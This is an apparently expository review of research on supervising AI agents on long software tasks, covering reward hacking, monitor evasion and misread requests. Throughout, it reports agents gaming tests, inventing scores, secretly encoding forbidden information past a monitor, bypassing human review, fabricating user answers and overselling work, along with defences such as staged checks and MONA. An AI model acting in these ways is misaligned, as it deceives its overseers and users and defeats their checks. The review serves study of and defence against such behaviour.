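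Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A supervisor who always kept the version with the highest visible score would have made the same choice.

But such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had created. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this was not deliberate hacking.

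SpecBench's comparison of models also suggests honest failure rather than cheating. Weaker models did nearly as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden tests, so their gaps were larger. On ImpossibleBench, where only cheating can earn a perfect score, more capable models generally cheated more. If SpecBench's gap mainly measured cheating, the stronger models might have had the larger gaps.

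Better visible tests helped only when the agent could use them. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, it barely changed.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Although it was longer than any of the reference solutions, its gap was only 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for unsupervised agents on the same task. Almost all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Its developers had used a suite of over 900 test programs that checked only valid code. But 150 of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests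 for this task came from that suite, so the comparison favours the supervised compiler.

SpecBench is good evidence that test results become more misleading on long projects, but weak evidence that agents cheat more on them. The shop would be misled either way, but the cause affects what its developers should do next, because a rule against cheating won't help an agent that can't make the parts work together.

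### Cheating in longer chains of work

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured cheating itself, using logs of every command and file access. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing missing records. Agents can do a step on its own or as part of a chain of up to seven, in which later steps need the files from earlier ones. Fixed rules flag behaviour such as reading the grader's files or inventing an intermediate result. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed cheats.

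Across 13 models, cheating was uncommon in chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. It jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, then levelled off. But the fifth step was the first that agents couldn't check for themselves, because the grader used hidden data or its own measurements. Thaman attributes the jump to this change, so it isn't clear evidence that length itself increases cheating.

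Chains of small tasks with fixed answers showed a similar but weaker trend, reaching 2.3% at five steps. This suggests that length may have some effect of its own. But each model attempted only five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five of 65 chains.

The harder versions of the tasks provide better evidence because they lengthened the honest route from a median of 12 tool calls to 23 while leaving the same shortcuts available. Cheating increased for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits the idea that agents turn to shortcuts when honest work takes much longer, although the harder versions also had tighter limits and more distractions.

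The model's training made a larger difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3 then learned mainly from example answers and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Other differences in their training could have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not cheat on these tasks, even though their training also included reinforcement learning.

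Some of the cheating was easy to recognise from the agents' written reasoning. Among models that displayed their reasoning, 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification, often that the exploit was a sensible way to save time. A supervisor could search a long record for such passages, but would miss the other 28%. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable aid to supervisors.

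### Long tasks with much stronger checks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the idea that long tasks inevitably let agents get away with cheating. Its 20 tasks would each take human experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing groups of servers, in a different programming language, and another is to build a copy of the messaging service Slack. Agents had two to ten hours and used an average of 27.2 million tokens per run.

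The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, for 1,300 runs in total. Every combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs. The researchers then audited every run with the help of a language model. In 13.8% of runs the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempted exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work that clearly bypassed the tests. None of those 132 submissions earned any reward.

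Much of this protection came from work the researchers did before the runs. They had an agent search each task for ways to pass without doing the work, then fixed the weaknesses it found. During the runs, software restricted what some agents could reach and checked for forbidden shortcuts. The final tests were also far more extensive than SpecBench's visible tests. The Kubernetes task has about 3,600 tests, and a tool for Java programmers has to match an existing tool in 68,186 comparisons. For some products, another agent tries out the finished application through its user interface.

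The result of zero is uncertain for two reasons. An exploit that passed both the final tests and the audit would count as an honest success, and Desai and colleagues say their audit can't detect cheating that leaves no trace. Even if the audit found every exploit, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend to about 2.8%, assuming the 132 cases were independent.

The supervisors avoided rewarding known cheats on very long tasks, but their checks took a lot of work and money to build and use. Eleven people wrote the 20 tasks, a single run can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full evaluation costs tens of thousands.

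Of the 526 failed runs that the researchers examined in detail, 41.6% ended in code that didn't work, 31.4% ran out of time, and 15.4% involved cheating (reward hacking). In some failing runs, the agent kept repeating the same action, a simple warning sign that was visible in the logs. Claude Code's success rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest streak of identical actions grew, and the rates for two other agent programs also fell steadily. A supervisor could count such repetitions automatically and stop a stuck agent early.

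### Checking the work in stages

A supervisor can catch some problems earlier by checking each stage separately. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a model and report how well the model performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and saw that the program never loaded the model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented scores. Recomputing the scores from the file would have exposed this before any later step relied on them.

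Adding checks of this kind lowered the cheating rate across all tasks from 6.5% to 4.4%. Protecting the grader's files and rejecting badly formed output worked slightly better, lowering it to 3.8%. Combining both of these with tighter limits on file access and unpredictable file names lowered the rate to 0.8%. The agents still completed almost as many tasks, 82.8% compared with 83.2%.

Before the agent writes the postage module, the shop's developers could use a stage check to confirm that the new system stores weights in kilograms. But if every check covers only one stage, the checks will have the same problem as SpecBench's visible tests. The developers also need checks that follow an order from the shopping basket to the final invoice.

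Supervisors can use the results of many checks to give partial credit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divided each of 46 long tasks into subtasks. If r is the score on a subtask, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight, then the total score for K subtasks is

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Suppose the shop's move has four subtasks, each with a weight of 1, and a final test with a weight of 2. An agent that completes three subtasks, half-completes the fourth and fails the final test scores 3.5/6, or about 0.58.

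A graded score gives a supervisor much more information than a pass or fail. Of 782 runs by 17 models, only 6.4% scored at least 0.95, the threshold for success, while 30.8% scored below 0.05. The other 62.8% had made progress that pass-or-fail grading would have hidden. In 14 runs, the agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75 but below the threshold, apparently because it wrongly thought it had finished, and those runs might need only a small correction.

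Li and colleagues describe the rewards as dense, but the grader checks only the final state of the files and programs. It runs once, after the agent has finished, so it can't stop an early mistake from spreading. Averaging the subtask scores can also hide a serious fault. If an agent failed only one of 20 equally weighted subtasks, the one that protects customers' card details, the project would score 0.95 and count as a success.

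### An agent that inspects the finished code

Supervisors often can't write thousands of tests for a new project, partly because different solutions can go wrong in different ways. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team therefore used an agent to inspect the finished code. The agent turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score.

To assess the inspector, the team used 104 projects that already had test suites. The team collected up to four attempts at each project by different models, then compared the inspector's scores with the test results. With the team's best instructions, the inspector chose the attempt with the highest test score 67.4% of the time. In a separate comparison of models using those instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 70.4%.

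The inspector also made mistakes. At first it often read the code without running it, so it approved programs that looked plausible but didn't work. After the team told it to run tests, it checked individual functions but failed to notice when a whole project couldn't start. It sometimes repaired bugs before grading the code, relied on tests the original agent had written, or explained away failed tests. The team fixed many of these problems by improving the instructions, but the longest and most detailed version made the inspector worse, and its choices matched the test results only 59.6% of the time.

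The inspector was better at comparing attempts than at deciding whether one was good enough. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the inspector, the attempts it rated 8 or higher, the mark for acceptable quality, had an average test score of only 0.615 out of 1. Supervisors could reasonably use such an inspector to choose which attempts to examine first, but its approval is poor evidence that a project is complete.

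The team also used an inspector to choose examples for training another model. The model scored 23.52 after training on about 9,100 selected examples and 21.61 after training on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 examples gave a score of 24.75. The 1.91-point advantage of selection over random choice was modest, since scores from the full set moved by more than three points between successive checkpoints.

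Asking the working agent to review its own record for signs of hacking takes fewer resources, but the results are less consistent. In an experiment on graphics programs, Zhao and colleagues asked for this review whenever the visible score improved, and the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, the same method raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Approving one step at a time

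The remedies so far are meant to detect bad work. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead changes training so that agents have less reason to learn long schemes that a supervisor might not detect. The paper focuses on multi-step reward hacking, where an agent needs at least two actions to obtain an undeserved reward.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to write ten tests for the postage function and then write the function. A supervisor rewards the tests if their expected prices are correct, but doesn't check whether they cover different kinds of order. The agent's second reward depends on how many of its own tests the function passes. The agent can score well by writing ten correct but almost identical tests for one kind of order, then a function that handles only that kind.

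Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this plan because the second reward also reinforces the choice of tests. At the first step, it trains the agent to maximise

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the later rewards and trains the agent to maximise

R₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the supervisor's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. At the second step, training uses R₂ + A₂ in the same way. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the supervisor expects to be useful.

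In the shop's case, the rewards might look like this, with γ equal to 1 and no separate approval yet:

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the function | Ordinary training, first step | MONA, first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Almost identical | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours the almost identical tests over the varied ones. MONA favours neither, but if the supervisor adds even a little approval for variety, it favours the varied tests.

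Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards for each step, so they differed only in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions. Ordinary training led the model to write simple tests that were easy to satisfy. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests it never saw. The supervisor had not rewarded variety in either case.

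In a second experiment, the model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to make a decision. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The monitor almost never detected this. With MONA, the model's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without knowing the applicant's nationality.

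The researchers tested longer planning in a small grid world where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it saw a block fall in. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole for extra reward, but agents trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to plan further ahead to complete the task, but it could still do so without cheating within a range of horizons.

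MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, so the shop's agent could still write a function that stores the ten expected answers. It also discourages good plans that the supervisor doesn't understand, so an agent trained with it would probably not have found AlphaGo's Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the loss of performance.

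The supervisor also has to base approval on their own judgement of the action, without looking at what happens afterwards. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and the hack returned.

For long tasks, the hardest choice may be how much of the agent's work the supervisor should judge at each step. An agent can carry out a whole scheme within a step that is too large, but smaller steps give the supervisor many more to judge. A run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench averages 239 rounds of action, so at one minute each a person would need about four hours to approve a single run. Training takes thousands of runs, so another model would have to do most of the approving, and the agent could learn to exploit that model's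 mistakes one step at a time.

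## Supervising tasks whose intention is partly unstated

Approving an agent's work step by step helps only if the supervisor can tell a good step from a bad one. That is hard when the person who set the task left out part of what they wanted. The supervisor then has to decide what the request meant before judging the result, and two careful supervisors can reach opposite verdicts on the same work.

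Suppose the online shop asks an agent to make its checkout faster. The agent removes the page where customers confirm their address, which shortens the average purchase by 20 seconds. This is a success if the shop cared only about speed, but a failure if it also wanted parcels to reach the right address. If it is a failure, the agent may have misread the request, or it may have realised that the shop would object and removed the page anyway because only speed was measured. The code is identical in both cases, but a clearer request should prevent only the misreading. An agent that disregards wishes it has understood needs different training or closer monitoring.

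### How often agents misread developers

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages to click through, but the agent built a page that scrolled endlessly. An incomplete or ambiguous request contributed to 44% of the misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes. Agents broke an explicit instruction more often, in 38% of episodes.

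The cause of a failure was often hard to establish. In 27% of episodes, the log did not contain enough evidence to identify it. When two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes, they agreed on the cause only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the kind of failure. The study also counts only objections that appear in the conversation, so it misses cases where developers fixed the code themselves without objecting.

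### A chess engine and the meaning of "ability"

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows how much a verdict can depend on one word. Hoang repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The instructions said the test would measure "your ability" to beat the best chess algorithms, and only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, in all 20 games. It won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

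Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short file that defined it as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file did not forbid engines. Astra read it at the start of all five new games, never used the engine and lost every game.

This difference is very unlikely to be luck. If the definition had no effect, the chance that the five games without an engine would be exactly the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130. But five games are too few to show how reliably the definition works. An engine was used in 0 of the 5 games with the definition, which gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to about 52% for the rate of engine use.

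Shorter wordings also worked. Hoang tried 41 of them three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Three other wordings reduced it to zero in ten, and with a linked file that said only "Your own knowledge." the rate was three in ten.

Hoang argues that the original result is weak evidence of deliberate cheating, because a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Astra may instead have understood that the designers wanted it to choose its own moves, and used the engine because nothing ruled it out. Astra didn't mention the engine, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since an agent might leave out a tool it considered ordinary or one it wanted to hide. The definition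 could have stopped Astra from using the engine in either case.

One way to separate these explanations is to ask the model what the user intended. When METR did this with o3, the model acknowledged every time that its plan to hack went against the user's intention. Another way is to keep the request the same and change the model's beliefs about its situation. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to game a task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A request means the same thing whether or not anyone is watching, so misreading alone can't explain the effect of oversight.

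Even if Astra did misread the test, the supervisor still has a problem. In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long points out that people who use AI for practical work need to know in advance that it will do what they intend. Hoang could try many wordings and see which worked, but the shop can't try out 41 versions of its checkout.

### Removing details on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by starting with a complete request and removing parts of it. They then know the full request, even though the agent receives only part of it.

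In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or producing a sales report, and made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context includes details such as which data source to trust, and constraints include what the agent may access. The researchers ran five models in each of four agent programs, for 20,160 runs in total. They graded every run against the complete request, including requirements the agent never saw.

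| Request | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually led to unfinished work, which a supervisor would notice. Problems caused by missing constraints were harder to spot, because agents completed as many tasks as they did with the full request but broke a rule they hadn't been told in every task they completed. It is debatable whether these runs should count as failures, since a new employee might also open a private folder if nobody had said it was private. The agents did not work out the missing rules for themselves, but the result doesn't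 show that they ignored rules they had understood.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents on requests to maintain live software, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. They wrote each of 69 tasks in 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Everything else stayed the same. A program compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed.

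Agents often guessed, and across five combinations of model and agent software, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27–46% of all runs. Results depended most on how clearly the request identified the target. When the request named it exactly, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct, compared with 9% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

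Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake could have affected a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). A supervisor therefore can't count on an agent to be more careful when more is at stake.

The agents in this experiment did not need anyone's approval before acting. Requiring approval should prevent some errors, but only if people read what they are approving. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Many of those actions were probably fine, but people who approve almost every prompt can easily miss a bad one.

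### Clarifying the request

The supervisor can first find out what the user wants before work begins. A capable agent could help by asking, but agents differ greatly in how often they do. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, asked in 44.5%. The rate also varied with the software around the model. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own program but in only 10.5% in another. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's program makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action.

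Huang and colleagues estimated how much the questions in their experiment could have helped if someone had answered them. For each run, they calculated

estimated success = (1 − C)J + CF

where C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the same agent's success rate on the complete version of the task. If the agent asked, the formula replaces its actual result with F, on the assumption that the answer would have supplied everything that was missing.

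Under this assumption, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints are missing. Agents succeed on about three-quarters of fully specified tasks, so the 3.2-point gain suggests they asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints. An agent that lacks a goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that lacks a constraint can finish without noticing. Users therefore have reason to state constraints themselves, even if they leave other details for the agent to ask about.

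Training an agent to ask good questions is harder than training it to ask often. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell incomplete software requests from complete ones, so an agent may ask about the wrong requests. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to be better at this, which asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and complete ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that details of an error were most strongly linked to success on software tasks, followed by details of the implementation and the computer's set-up. Abstract statements of the goal contributed less. Extra questions took up users' time and filled the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

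Even after clarification, someone has to judge the finished work, because people often don't know what they want until they see something wrong. The shop's developers might never mention the address page, and realise its value only when parcels start going missing.

### Writing a rubric

The simplest automated way to judge such work is to ask a language model for one overall score, but a single score can hide quirks in how the model grades. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so several of OpenAI's models began to mention them.

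A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria that people can inspect. The score is typically a weighted average, like the subtask scores in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, except that each criterion is either met or not met.

The Qwen team tried this for websites in *The Verification Horizon*. Eight models attempted 671 tasks, and a language model graded the results using screenshots and source code. Each task had a checklist, averaging about 26 items. Of these items, 38% covered functions, 19% covered content, and the rest covered appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

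The rubric scores ranked the eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.905, depending on which model did the grading. The reported Kendall's tau implies that the graders put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people. But when comparing two individual websites, the graders matched the human choice only 34–41% of the time. Guessing would match about a third of the time if ties counted as a third possible verdict.

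Both results can be true because errors on single websites partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks. A supervisor could use such a grader to choose between models, but should not trust it to decide whether a single website is good. A second grader might not help much. The two grading models agreed with each other on about 27 of the 28 pairs, more often than either agreed with people, so they probably shared some mistakes.

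### What happens when agents train on a rubric

Training puts more pressure on a rubric than ranking does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions, with rubric scores as the reward. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers then checked the answers with three leading models not used in training.

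With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the three models' scores had levelled off. All three rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as satisfied early in medical training, and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for claims that the answer never stated, or treated a related topic as the right one.

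Better grading did not fix the flaws in the rubric itself. The researchers compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the same model before training. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

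This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Suppose the shop wants a help page about returns, and its rubric gives three points each for mentioning the deadline, the cost of postage and the exceptions, and one point for making no false statements. A short, accurate page that leaves out the exceptions scores 7 out of 10. A long page that covers all three but gets an exception wrong scores 9.

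Mahmoud and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each training configuration only once and used only language models as judges. Still, it is a useful warning sign when the same judges reach very different verdicts with and without the rubric, and a supervisor can check for this by occasionally asking graders which answer they prefer overall.

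*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't optimise for the same list every time, but dropout can't add a requirement that nobody wrote down. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how hacking starts by planting known biases in a grader, which let them identify when a model began to exploit them.

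### Using the product as a customer would

The Qwen team's static graders received only code and fixed screenshots, so they could not check whether a menu opened or a form rejected an invalid address. Models trained against these graders learned to write increasingly long styling and program code, which raised their scores without a matching improvement in the websites.

The team therefore built a judge that operates the page. First, a model reads the rubric and information about the page, then plans actions such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records what happens. Finally, a model grades the recording and source code against the rubric. The recording shows if the shop's "Buy" button does nothing, even when there is a lot of code behind it.

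Models trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks than those trained with the static graders, and the length of their code stayed stable. The team also used the judge to select the best of four attempts as training examples, which raised an intermediate model's score on a human-evaluated benchmark from 78 to 84.

The judge plans all its actions before it sees the result of any of them. This reduces costs and keeps an early mistake from ruining the whole inspection, but the judge can't follow up on something odd as a human tester would. It also depends on its rubric. If the rubric doesn't mention the missing address page, the judge could confirm that a faster checkout works perfectly and never flag the omission.

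### Learning from users' reactions

Users know more about what they want than any rubric records, and they reveal some of it as they work. The Qwen team analysed 125,528 records of senior software engineers using a coding assistant. A language model labelled the engineers' reactions in 535,737 rounds of conversation, each made up of one user message and the assistant's response. Excluding messages that first described a task, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

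This signal is sparse, since more than three-quarters of rounds contain no clear verdict. It is also ambiguous, because satisfied engineers usually moved straight to their next request, but someone who hadn't yet noticed a bug would do the same. Complaints were clearer, and the labelling model labelled 81.8% of them with high confidence. But a complaint may be unfair, or the user may have changed their mind, so the team had the model record separately whether each reaction was reasonable.

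People who complain also rarely say which part of a long response was wrong. When the team left rejected responses out of ordinary training, the average score on three software benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Reducing their weight by a fifth instead raised the score to 44.4%. Much of the work in rejected responses was evidently worth learning from.

The team's best method treats each response S as a unit and calculates

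r = log p(S) − log p₀(S)

where p(S) is the probability that the model now assigns to that response, and p₀(S) is the probability it assigned before this training. Training pushes r up for responses that users approved and down for those they rejected. The model learns from neutral responses in the ordinary way, by predicting the text.

Compared with ordinary training on the same conversations, this raised the score on SWE-Bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8% and on the company's internal Aone-bench from 14.8% to 28.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified tasks that the model failed to solve, it also wasted less effort and communicated problems more clearly, according to an automated judge. These gains are substantial, but they don't show that the model became better at inferring users' unstated wishes, because most of the benchmarks test whether an agent can repair code.

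### How people misjudge the work

All of these methods rely on human judgement somewhere, and an agent can learn to look successful to the people who judge it. Rogero mentions an early example in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it instead, which fooled the human observer.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with language models, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people tend to prefer. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. These models were much weaker than today's,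 so the exact figures may not carry over.

In newer work, the Qwen team reports that human evaluators still tended to favour websites that looked impressive but didn't work properly. A well-designed rubric reduced this tendency and made the evaluators agree more often. Rubrics can therefore help people as well as models, as long as people can still report problems the rubric leaves out.

Experts with enough time can also apply standards that nobody wrote into a test. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed automatic scoring on 38% of software issues. METR also checked the code for missing documentation, inadequate tests, poor formatting and other faults that would stop a project from accepting it, and concluded that automatic scoring had overestimated what the agent could do.

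### Conduct in real coding sessions

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions. Overselling means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when nobody ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the work without permission.

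The researchers had to decide what counted as permission, because users seldom say exactly which checks an agent may skip. Under their rules, "commit this" did not authorise an agent to bypass a failing test, but "yes" did if the agent had just explained the bypass. They used Claude Opus 5 to apply these rules to each session, then used GPT-5.6 Sol to argue against every finding Opus had marked as severe.

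Of the sessions from a public dataset, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion, possibly because that user had written detailed rules for reviewing code. Evasion is much easier to identify when someone has stated what the checks are, so a low rate elsewhere may partly reflect a lack of written rules.

In one severe case, an agent removed the requirement for human review, merged its code into the main version and then restored the requirement. In another, an agent rightly tried to ask the user 16 questions about their preferences, but the question tool was broken and returned only empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions. The user found out only after wondering why no questions had appeared.

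Other cases were harder to classify. One agent repeatedly overrode the protection on the main version of the code, and the user kept asking it to commit more changes. The user may have been glad to skip the usual process, or may not have noticed the overrides.

Public complaints suggest that users are more familiar with AIs doing more than they were asked than with AIs cheating on a measure. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody verified the reports, and users can recognise an unwanted change more easily than a hidden exploit, so the true proportions could be quite different.

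## Agents that reward themselves or choose their own goals

An overeager agent starts from a user's request, but some agents are given a reward that doesn't depend on any request. This intrinsic reward is based on the agent's own predictions, confidence or learning, not on its success at an assigned task. An agent with an intrinsic reward may still work on a problem that a person chose. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") also picks its own goals.

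With an intrinsic reward, an agent's score can keep rising while its work gets worse. If the agent also chooses its own goal, a supervisor has nothing to compare the work with until someone finds out what the agent was trying to do.

### Curiosity as a reward

A curious agent learns to predict what it will observe after each action, and it earns a reward when its prediction is wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

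r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

where x is the current observation, a is the action and x′ is the next observation. The function φ condenses an observation into a short list of numbers, and f is the agent's prediction of that list.

Suppose a single number describes each room in a maze. When the agent first enters a room, it predicts 3 and observes 5, so it earns a reward of (3 − 5)² = 4. After several visits, it predicts 4.9 and earns 0.01. It can now earn more by going somewhere new.

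Adding a curiosity reward helps when the task's own reward is sparse. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone didn't find it in any trial. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers also trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them video games. One version scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although points had no effect on its reward. Another reached 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

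Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked so well because designers make games that keep showing successful players something new. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew long enough to break the software running the game. The reward was equally frequent in all these cases, but whether it led to behavior a person wanted depended on the game.

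### The noisy screen

Now suppose that the maze contains a television that shows either 0 or 10 at random. The best prediction is 5, so the squared error is always 25. Learning can't reduce this error, and no room in the maze gives as much reward. An agent rewarded only for prediction error should therefore stay in front of the screen.

Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the screen as reward hacking. Prediction error is a proxy for useful new information, and random noise produces a lot of error without providing any.

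Researchers have known about this problem since 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time. This is called learning progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give a recent version:

r = expected log error before the latest update − log error now

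A second model estimates the earlier error. Here is how the two rewards compare in the maze, using natural logarithms:

| What the agent observes | Earlier error | Error now | Curiosity reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A room it is getting to know | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| A familiar room | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The random screen | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Hou and colleagues tested this on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observations with noise. Adding the noise reduced the share of situations explored from 76.5% to 67.0% for the agent rewarded for learning progress, and from 90.9% to 12.8% for one curiosity method. The curiosity method explored more when there was no noise, so rewarding learning progress leads to less exploration in some environments.

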